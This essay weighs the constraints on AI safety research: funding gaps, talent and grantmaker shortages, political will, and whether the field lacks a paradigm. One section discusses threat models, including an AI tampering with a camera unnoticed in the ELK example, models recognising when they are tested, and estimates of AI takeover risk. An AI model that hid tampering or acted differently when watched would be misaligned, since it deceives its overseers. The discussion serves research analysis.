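A short gap in funding can drive people out of research, even if the money eventually arrives. R01 grants usually last four or five years, after which scientists can apply to renew them. Some successful renewals arrive late for administrative reasons. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university payrolls to tax, census and publication records to compare the staff of laboratories whose money arrived more than 30 days late with staff whose funding was uninterrupted. More than a fifth of the grants renewed between 2005 and 2018 had such a gap.

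In laboratories with only one R01 grant, an interruption in funding raised the chance that a staff member would have no job in the United States by three percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. It was twice as large for graduate students and postdocs, while faculty members kept their jobs. Of the people who stopped working in the US because of an interruption, about half appear to have left the country and most published less afterwards. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

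Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had taken another job by the time the money arrived. In laboratories with several R01 grants, a gap in one had no measurable effect on anyone's employment or earnings. A second funder can therefore be valuable to a small organisation even if it adds little to the total budget. Many AI safety groups rely heavily on one donor, so their junior staff are in much the same position as staff in a single-grant laboratory.

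By the mid-1970s, the US Department of Defense had, for political reasons, permanently cut its funding of university research by nearly two thirds from its level around 1970. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found in *Retreating from Science* that universities then had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry, where some obtained more patents. Defence patents that drew on science at first increased in the most affected areas but declined in the long run, so a funder that looked only at the first few years might have concluded that the cuts had helped.

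The cuts of 2025 are too recent for such a study. Between February and August that year, the NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Laboratories had already spent about half of the money awarded, some of it on projects they could no longer finish. Oliveira and colleagues estimate the lost economic output at $6.29 billion, but they calculated this by multiplying the withdrawn money by a standard factor of 2.56. They say their data cannot yet show what the cuts caused.

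Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs shortly after the changes began for *Before the Exodus?* (2026). Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months earlier. Some who expect to leave may stay, and people may misremember how they felt. But Tham and colleagues' results suggest that some of those who do leave will not return, even if the NIH restores the money.

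### Long grants and changes of topic

In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding leading life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, supports people instead of specific projects. It gives them several years to try new directions and tolerates early failure. NIH grants fund planned projects, and only about a fifth of applications to renew an R01 succeed in a given year. The Hughes scientists went on to produce highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants, and explored more new subjects. They also published more papers that attracted little attention, as one would expect from people who take more risks.

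Hughes scientists also receive generous budgets and a prestigious title, so tolerance of failure may explain only part of the difference. They were already outstanding when the institute chose them, and the same freedom might do less for beginners. A 2026 evidence review, Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment*, also concludes that long and flexible grants encourage more exploratory research than short or tightly specified ones, but Tham and colleagues say it remains unclear how far and under what conditions this applies in science.

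Longer grants can also reduce the number of people a funder supports. In 2026 the NIH began making fewer grants and committing more years of money to each. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports that the NIH's budget looked intact on paper, but that at one point in the year it had made only about 2,300 new grants, half as many as at the same point in 2025. Much of a drop like this can come from accounting. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and supports 100 projects, each of which costs $1 million a year for four years. Normally it starts 25 new projects a year and continues 75. If it pays for all four years of each new project in advance, the continuing projects still take $75 million, and the remaining $25 million pays for only six new ones. The funder can start more projects as the old ones end, but many young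 researchers may have left by then.

A funder that wants more work on a neglected subject can also pay scientists to switch to it. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the economist Kyle Myers, who used NIH data to estimate the cost. He found that a funder has to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to make a scientist change direction by one standard deviation, which he calls a qualitatively small difference. This implies that the original funding was about $330,000 a year. Scientists presumably resist moving because their knowledge, equipment and reputation are worth less in a new subject.

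Machine learning researchers seem to have moved into AI safety much more cheaply, since most have no recorded link to the field's funders. But those who moved without a grant were the ones who found the subject most attractive. Persuading the rest could cost far more, so the low average cost of past moves is a poor guide to the cost of the next one. The cost is probably also higher for subjects such as agent foundations, which take longer to learn.

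### Philanthropy in young fields

Medical research was large and well established long before these changes in its funding. The closest evidence on how money affects young fields comes from history. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published case studies of early growth in fields and movements such as bioethics, geriatrics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology and the conservative legal movement in the United States. He concluded that the obvious methods often work. Donors who wanted to build an academic field paid for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and many of these fields grew. The John M. Olin Foundation, for example, paid for law and economics programmes at leading American law schools.

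The cases differed greatly in who provided the money, how closely donors directed the work, and how much of the growth came from outside events. Relations with neighbouring sciences could also matter. Cryonics, the practice of freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, met hostility from scientists who study how cold affects living tissue. In 1982 their professional society changed its rules to allow it to exclude cryonics practitioners. More money alone would probably not have won these scientists over. AI safety is in a better position, since leading machine learning conferences now accept hundreds of its papers a year.

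Nanotechnology shows how money can enlarge a field without advancing its original aim. Early advocates wanted to build machines that assemble products atom by atom. When the US government began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, most of the money went to chemistry and materials science, and very little to such machines. Something similar could happen in AI safety if larger budgets mainly attract work that suits existing researchers, such as making chatbots more reliable, instead of work on the dangers that first motivated the field.

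Like the histories of RLHF and sparse autoencoders, these case studies may favour successes. Philanthropists may also have chosen fields that were already about to grow. Muehlhauser's employer was trying to build up a young field, so it had an interest in the answer.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has had one sudden loss of funding that resembles a natural experiment. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in early 2022. Within months it had pledged about $160 million in total to causes that included AI and pandemics. Its traceable grants to AI safety between February and August came to $18.7 million. One estimate that includes other grants puts the AI safety total at about $32 million, roughly 70% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund stopped paying,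 and some recipients had to give money back.

Subtracting $18.7 million from $160 million does not give the amount that AI safety lost, because the larger figure covers causes besides AI safety and the smaller one leaves out grants that nobody could trace. Whatever the amount, the loss had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's safety research.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which makes the effect hard to measure. The number of AI safety papers on arXiv doubled within a year, but this does not show that the lost money did not matter. Suppose the collapse had removed 60 of the roughly 300 technical researchers McAleese counted in 2022. At that year's rate of 1.4 papers per researcher, the field would have lost about 85 papers, and the increase of 463 would have hidden the loss. Growth might have been even faster if the fund had survived.

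Comparing organisations that relied on the fund with similar ones that did not would work better, since ChatGPT affected both. To be fair, the comparison would need groups working on similar subjects, because ChatGPT helped research on language models more than theoretical work. Other donors may also have rescued some of the recipients. Redwood Research, for example, received $6.6 million from the fund in July 2022, but it also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year and $5.3 million the next. If Redwood did well afterwards, that would be weak evidence of how a group with no other donor fared.

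The sample is also small. With 20 organisations in each group, and a standard deviation in output as large as the mean, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 60%. Following individual grant recipients would give a larger sample and include more students and junior researchers, who were the most likely to leave when NIH money arrived late.

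## What people working in AI safety say is scarce

Nobody has studied the FTX collapse closely enough to show how much the loss of funding set back AI safety. Funders, employers and campaigners therefore rely mostly on their own experience to judge what is scarce. Their answers have changed since 2021 and still vary with the speaker's job.

### How the answer changed with the money

In a 2021 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, one participant estimated that $5 billion to $10 billion was ready for alignment work, but said that every project that seemed very promising already had funding. Another asked whether this meant the problem was hard, in which case donors would have to fund unpromising projects too. The first replied that projects chosen at random had almost no chance of helping, and that easy money would attract people who only pretended to do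 the work.

Charlie Steiner (2021), in *How to turn money into AI safety?*, had also heard that money was going unspent, but did not think talented people were scarce. Steiner blamed shortages of training, of research groups that could employ trained people, and of funders' capacity to check applicants. New employees need an experienced supervisor, which limits how fast a group can grow. Funders who lack the time to examine a proposal closely rely on the applicant's reputation, which newcomers don't have.

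By 2023 money was short, at least for small projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and new groups, was unsure of its future income. It put on hold about 40% of the grants it considered good enough to make, and in September it appealed for donations. One applicant emailed twice in four months without a reply, so the fund seems to have been short of staff time as well.

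In 2026, as Coefficient Giving expanded quickly, people working in AI safety usually said the field was short of people. That February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to this. The organisers also reported a broad consensus that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint, but they drew this from memos attendees had written rather than from the survey. They did not report how many memos supported it, and a language model wrote most of their summary, though they checked its claims.

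The survey asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, and let people choose up to three from a list of 14. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three areas at random, about 21% would have chosen each one. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy, pressure on companies, and relations between China and the United States. Because the question was about additional resources, respondents could think research was very important and still believe it already had enough. If they also thought talent was scarce, they may have meant political and organisational talent more than researchers.

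One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and presented their agreement as the view of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that such people represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the group was selective but said that attendees had voted on which memos to feature, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. Other critics thought the meeting under-represented academic machine learning researchers and people who want to pause AI development. Both groups might have named different shortages.

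The changes since 2021 fit the theory of complementary inputs, since a field that gets more money should start to run short of something else. But different people were speaking each time, so the changes may also reflect differences in their circumstances. For example, a fund that supports individuals can run out of money while a billionaire's foundation has plenty, as seems to have happened in 2023.

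### Which people employers cannot find

"Talent" covers very different jobs. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report by the fellowship programme MATS based on 31 interviews, sorts researchers into three types. Connectors start new lines of research, Iterators run experiments within existing ones, and Amplifiers manage and communicate. Large AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through their backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than 10 people also wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 needed Amplifiers as well.

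In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They had plenty of junior candidates but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they hired mainly people who could already work alone. A three-month fellowship was often too short to show who could do this. Interviewees also expected AI systems to take over much of the routine experimental work, and most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years. Some large organisations had the capacity to grow but were held back by internal headcount limits.

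*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) gives a different list of the hardest people to find: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), the April review that gave the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows, also found a shortage of senior operations staff. A good head of operations can make it possible to hire several more researchers, so what looks like a shortage of researchers may sometimes be a shortage of managers.

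### Grantmakers

Grantmakers investigate projects and recommend which ones a donor should pay for. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work. Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving, recalled seemingly good proposals that it rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them.

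Coefficient Giving's technical safety team provides some evidence for this. It tripled its staff in about a year, and by one of the funder's own counts, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team thought the value it got per dollar stayed about the same. If good projects had been running out, that value should have fallen. But the team was judging its own grants, and most were too recent to have produced results.

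The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, was not convinced. Alexander named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including Apollo Research, METR and MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to choose its grants. Alexander argued that if they do it well, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if they do it badly, the fund should stop.

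Muehlhauser replied that an organisation's plans might be too new for Coefficient Giving to have examined, or its renewal might be waiting in a queue. More staff would solve both problems. But they would not close the funding gaps of organisations that want other donors so that they depend less on Coefficient Giving, or of those that could use more money well but not well enough to meet its standard. Muehlhauser added that new staff would spend much of their time designing projects and looking for founders, which takes far longer than assessing applications.

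Another commenter divided a rough estimate of 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, or about three typical organisations, which does not sound like an impossible workload. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if someone funded them, which nobody knows.

The amount each employee handles also varies widely between funders. In mid-2026, Manifund listed 70 staff at Coefficient Giving for an expected $1 billion of AI safety grants, or about $14 million each, and two at the OpenAI Foundation for an expected $250 million, or $125 million each. The 70 presumably include managers and support staff, since Hazell's worldwide estimate is below 70.

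A funder can also spend less time on each grant. Coefficient Giving now usually requires approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. It still calls staff time its main limit, but how much that limits it depends partly on how thoroughly it chooses to check each grant.

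### Political will

Some people who lobby governments think the main constraint lies outside research. They think companies and governments already ignore much of what researchers know, so new methods would change little. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, once thought that preventing misalignment would require deep new insights. Shlegeris now thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the problem, but has become much more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or will to adopt.

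The nonprofit SaferAI rates how well companies manage risk, and the best score, Anthropic's, was 35%. A company that copied the best practices found anywhere in the industry would score 59%, so Anthropic could gain 24 points by adopting what other companies already do. The remaining 41 points are harder to interpret, because the practices needed to earn them may be known but unused, or may not exist yet.

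Greenblatt has become less optimistic about what political will could achieve. Greenblatt now puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 19% with a strong international agreement, up from an earlier estimate of 7%, compared with 45% if efforts stay near their present level. Part of the agreement's benefit would come from the extra time to do and apply technical safety research, so even this argument for political will assumes that the research continues.

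A simple formula shows how the two depend on each other. Let K be the share of the risk that known methods could remove if everyone used them fully, and A the extent to which people use them. The share of risk removed is then

R = K × A

If K is 50% and A is 40%, existing methods remove 20% of the risk. Raising A by ten percentage points would increase that to 25%, while raising K by ten points would increase it to 24%. If a point of each costs the same, adoption is the better target whenever A is lower than K. But nobody has measured either quantity, and they are not fully separate, because research that makes a safeguard cheaper can raise adoption without any change in politics.

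Campaigners argue that the field has neglected adoption. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had about 203 full-time equivalents in research and 56 in advocacy, or 3.6 to one. His estimate does not show what the best ratio would be. His group had failed to win support from the field's main funders, which gave him a reason to think they undervalued advocacy.

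Advocacy can do harm, while an unsuccessful experiment usually doesn't. The policy writer Dean Ball, for example, worries that governments that act early will lock in bad rules. Political attention also grew quickly without a large increase in advocates. By mid-2026, about 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023.

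### Checking the testimony

People tend to notice a shortage of whatever they are looking for. Coefficient Giving has money and needs people to spend it. Research leads with a budget look for senior staff, and campaigners look for politicians who will listen. Each may be right about their own organisation. For example, a group with money for ten posts but only one supervisor would report a shortage of talent, while a group with five supervisors but no money would report a shortage of funding. A survey of the first group alone would suggest that more money is useless.

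Many of these statements also had a practical purpose. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and the Long-Term Future Fund was asking for donations. The sources are not independent of one another either. The career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, which also describes a severe shortage of grantmakers, discloses that Coefficient Giving is the main funder of its publisher, 80,000 Hours. MATS depends on some of the same donors. The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* acknowledges that it relies heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers.

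Pay would be a better guide to what is scarce. If senior researchers are the scarce input, their salaries should rise faster than those of juniors, but no published series compares the two. MATS raised its summer fellowship stipend by 28%, from $15,000 in 2026 to $19,200 in 2027, and doubled each fellow's computing budget to $24,000. It already had 17 applicants for every offer, so it did not need higher pay to fill its places. It may have wanted stronger applicants, or it may have had more money.

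An unfilled post shows only that an employer can't find enough people at the pay it offers and the standard it sets. Muehlhauser reported that Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people than it planned to, and had extended a deadline because too few had applied. One commenter answered that an employer who turns away qualified people over a vague lack of "fit" is not short of talent. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though some reject more than 97% of applicants. Their standards must limit numbers more than their capacity does. Nobody has tested how the rejected applicants would have performed, so it is unclear whether those standards are too high.

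Rejection rates are easy to find but hard to interpret.

| Programme | Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| Alignment Project | First round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 8% |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

The Long-Term Future Fund's figures come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023). The fund accepted a larger share of applications just before it ran short of money than it had in 2020. The rate also depends on how it is defined. For almost the same period as the table's second row, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 37%, or 50% without the applications that the fund dismissed at first glance. A low rate can simply mean that many unsuitable people applied. The FTX Future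 Fund accepted only about 4% of applications in 2022, although it had far more money and, according to a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, probably lower standards.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 people reached the last stage in 2026, where mentors chose whom they were willing to take. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made offers to 126 and put 63 on a waiting list. With more places, MATS might therefore have taken up to 63 more fellows whom mentors already considered good enough, an increase of 50%. Taking the 615 whom mentors didn't rank would have required mentors with more time or lower standards.

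MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety, so there does not seem to be a large surplus of people at that level. Less selective programmes may place a smaller share of their alumni in the field.

Unspent money would be the most direct evidence that funding is not the constraint. In its review of 2024, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been too slow to increase its spending on technical safety, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff. But published totals don't show how much a funder had meant to give. Coefficient Giving's commitments have also grown quickly since then, so any shortage of grantmakers slowed its growth but didn't stop it.

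The shortage of grantmakers may soon become more obvious. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies go public. If they gave the lower amount and 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would receive another $1.85 billion a year, roughly the total of Manifund's figures for 2026. With the same number of grantmakers, each would have to direct about twice as much money, or some of it would go unspent.

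## The argument that AI safety lacks a basic concept

Some AI safety researchers think that funding more researchers, grantmakers or campaigners would achieve little, because the field has not found the concepts it needs to work on its main problem. They often borrow the language of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) to mean an achievement that a scientific community accepts as a model for later work. Newton's mechanics, for example, gave astronomers a set of problems and showed them what a solution looked like. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools argue about the basics, and nobody can say which facts matter.

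The argument about AI safety runs as follows:

1. AI safety is still pre-paradigmatic.
2. Without agreed standards, funders and newcomers favour work whose results are easy to judge.
3. Such work does not reach the central difficulty, which is controlling what an AI system aims for once it is far more capable than its overseers.
4. More people and money will therefore add little until someone finds the right concepts.

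Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most safety researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in its *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise to drown out what little progress was being made elsewhere".

Some evidence suggests that the field lacks agreed problems. *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* (Meister, 2025) announced a research programme in Sydney for mathematicians who wanted to contribute but had no clear way to do so. One of its main aims was to identify the guiding questions, which a mature field would already know. But AI safety also has standard methods such as RLHF, and nearly three quarters of its conference papers fall into three topics. Wentworth accepts that a paradigm has partly formed, but objects that it has formed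 around the wrong problems.

### Why easy problems attract researchers

Wentworth imagines two new graduates with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

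This selection can be strong even if nobody prefers easy problems. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems, and after a year 10% of those on hard problems and 60% of those on easy ones have results. If funders renew only the grants that produced results, five people remain on hard problems and 30 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 14%, and after another such year it is below 3%. Wentworth concedes that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, so the model doesn't show whether researchers are working on the wrong problems.

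Wentworth also thinks many people turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to start, and find a justification later. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics doctorate, and letting them form a community separate from the existing field. The essay gives no data on how such people have performed. One later reviewer replied that it was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what it criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can solve.

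Some researchers may also have left theory because of MIRI's pessimism, regardless of what funders preferred. A commenter on the essay pointed out that MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, so when it all but declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was hopeless.

### The central difficulty

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, reviewed a range of research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI system's capabilities will suddenly extend to many new areas, but the training that kept it well behaved will not carry over. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection gave people desires that used to lead to more children, but once people were clever enough, they invented contraception.

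Soares illustrated the problem with the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which is much simpler than human values. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. Engineers could train a system to make diamonds in many settings, but Soares said they had almost no idea how to ensure that it would still pursue that goal after a jump in capability. Training a system to be truthful is even harder, because truth is much harder to define. Soares concluded that most of the plans either assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it. Wentworth's research on whether different minds form the same concepts was one of the few exceptions.

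Soares welcomed work on interpretability. But he thought it would solve the central problem only if the tools kept working after the jump, people could aim that kind of system at a chosen goal, and researchers understood the system well enough to do so.

ELK shows more concretely why extra effort of the usual kind might fail. In the standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. They train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions about what the guard knows, using cases where people can check the answers. This training could produce a reporter that gives what the guard knows or one that gives what a person would conclude from the camera. Their answers differ only when tampering with the camera has gone unnoticed, and people cannot label those cases correctly, so even a million more examples that people can check would not show which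 reporter the training had produced.

Experiments can still provide some evidence about this. Researchers can set up cases in which they know about the tampering but leave that knowledge out of the training data, then check which kind of reporter they get. Redwood Research built test sets along these lines in 2023. It is unclear whether the results would hold for a system that understands things no person does.

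Paul Christiano, whose organisation had proposed ELK, answered that Soares's argument was too vague to explain why the problem is hard. AI models have become far more capable since 2022, and on several measures newer ones are better aligned. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because some models can tell when they are being tested, and because he expects the break at a level of capability that models may not have reached.

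### The case for working on real systems

In 2016 Christiano argued for what he called prosaic AI alignment. He thought people might build human-level AI by scaling up known methods such as neural networks, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In that case researchers did not have to wait for a theory of intelligence, because they already had small versions of the systems they would need to align. If they failed to align these systems, a clear explanation of why would help persuade companies and governments to be careful.

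"Prosaic" describes the systems, so research on aligning them can still be theoretical. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which MATS describes as looking for a theoretically grounded way to explain what neural networks do. Its researchers write precise proposals and then search for cases where those proposals would fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, was sceptical of this work in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He pointed out that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", and expected progress in alignment to be empirical too.

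Researchers at AI companies mostly agree. OpenAI's 2025 account of its approach describes safety as a science in which researchers learn from releasing models step by step, not only from theoretical principles. In early 2026 Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. The companies do not dismiss theory altogether. OpenAI helped fund the Alignment Project partly to support conceptual work outside the leading laboratories, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

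The history of interpretability supports the view that concepts come from repeated work on real systems, since researchers would not have thought of superposition without first finding polysemantic neurons in trained networks. But it also shows how much a concept can help, because superposition gave researchers a reason to try a tool they already had.

Yudkowsky replies that trial and error takes too long. His example in *AGI Ruin* is the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope is never more than a quarter. The signal that trains a network is multiplied by this slope at every layer, so after ten layers, ignoring the connection weights, it shrinks to less than a millionth of its original size. The rectified linear unit, max(0, x), avoids this problem because its slope is 1 for every positive input.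 Although this function is very simple, it became popular only around 2010. Yudkowsky thinks that people could solve alignment in 100 years with unlimited attempts, but that they will have to get it right the first time it matters.

The example can also support the other side. Kunihiko Fukushima had used the rectified linear unit in 1969, so the field already had the idea. Researchers found a reason to prefer it only when they began training deeper networks on faster computers.

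### Paying for theory

A view between these positions is that funders can buy concepts by hiring able theorists. Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the largest attempt so far. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, leads it, and many of its first staff came from that institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applies mathematics to how neural networks learn. Resolution launched in June 2026 and plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving announced $160 million in support a month later, as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of this, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The whole process took six weeks.

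Resolution criticises companies' methods as reactive and argues that, although they may work, there is no principled account of when they will fail. It calls for reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can control. Those reasons could come from a better theory of how neural networks learn, or from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes acceptably small if training time and data are large enough.

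Such a guarantee might still have little practical use. If the proof shows only that the chance is below 1/√n after n training examples, getting that bound down to one in a million takes a trillion examples. A bound of 1/n would need only a million. Guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms, but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to prove one for them. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then change real training to fit those assumptions as closely as possible.

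Resolution names five promising research areas and admits that it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41%. If all five depended on the same missing concept, it would be close to 10%. Resolution responds that partial successes can combine. For example, learning theory might show when to intervene in training, and scalable oversight might show what behaviour to aim for. This is also its reason for putting the work in one organisation, since separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years.

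Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, has taken a different approach with the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence", he told Be Giant in *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that Coefficient Giving's initial $10 million will help bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full semester begins in January 2027. The visitors will learn the existing theories in seminars and working groups, and publish in lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow.

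Governments are paying for theory too. UK AISI describes three of the 60 projects in the Alignment Project's first round:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. Its designers train the checker to have as little agency as possible.
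- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. They will study, for instance, what a system should remember and what it should forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make them easier to predict and steer.

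Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports 15 further projects with up to £500,000 each. One of them, listed in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, aims to make the ELK problem precise. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) set out the case for the programme, arguing that scientific models of the world combined with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI safe.

None of these projects has had time to produce much. The table suggests what would count as evidence that each is working.

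| Project | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A theory predicts when a training method will fail on a large model, and the prediction comes true | Its theorems need assumptions that real networks badly violate |
| MAISI | Visitors define problems that other researchers take up | They prove theorems nobody uses and return to their old subjects |
| Scientist AI | The checker catches planted errors and deception without making the system much less useful | The system is far weaker than ordinary models, or develops aims of its own |
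| Incentives and information | The rules still work on AI systems that try to get round them | The rules work only if designers already know what the system wants |
| Predictable training | Large models turn out as predicted, and researchers can steer them | The predictions hold only for small networks, or don't help with control |

Resolution says it would also be useful to find obstacles that show alignment is difficult. That is true when an obstacle rules out a whole class of methods. But if every failed project counted as an obstacle, no result could show that the money had been badly spent.

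Yudkowsky argued in 2022 against paying "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each to work on alignment. He thought people who excel in fields with quick feedback might do worse without it, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He had slightly more hope for promising large rewards, paid afterwards, to anyone who produced good work, but that also requires judges who can recognise it. He was not wholly pessimistic about outsiders, and described a safer world in which half of the people entering string theory had switched to alignment and made real progress.

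Mathematical ability may not be enough. A theory mentor at MATS rates applicants by multiplying their philosophical skill by their mathematical skill, so someone with 5 out of 10 for each would score 25, while someone with 9 for mathematics and 1 for philosophy would score only 9. The mentor worries that a strong mathematician with little philosophical skill would not see which assumptions and theorems are useful. But mathematicians often say that the definitions are the hard part. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes one of his best results as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries were right. A good mathematician may therefore have much of the skill that AI safety needs, but has usually practised it in a subject where others can check the result.

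These grants also bear on the claim that funders favour work that is easy to judge. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, worth up to 16% of the $1 billion it expected to commit in 2026, went to an organisation built around theory. But Irving and his colleagues already had strong reputations, and an unknown theorist with no results may find it as hard to get money as Alice did.

### How two sciences found a paradigm

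Kuhn's own example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of it as leading experimenters. They still made lasting discoveries. Stephen Gray found in 1729 that some materials carry electricity and others do not, and a few years later Charles Du Fay distinguished two kinds of charge. In 1745 and 1746 Ewald von Kleist and Pieter van Musschenbroek separately discovered the Leyden jar, which stores a powerful charge. Existing theories explained it poorly. Benjamin Franklin, a Philadelphia printer who had only recently taken up the subject, explained in 1747 that one side of the jar gains as much charge as the other loses. Kuhn thought this explanation did the most to win over other researchers.

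Franklin, a newcomer, supplied the concept on his own, as Wentworth and Tsimerman might hope. But he needed the Leyden jar, which came from experimenters working with cruder theories, so the case does not support the idea that work done before a paradigm is mostly wasted.

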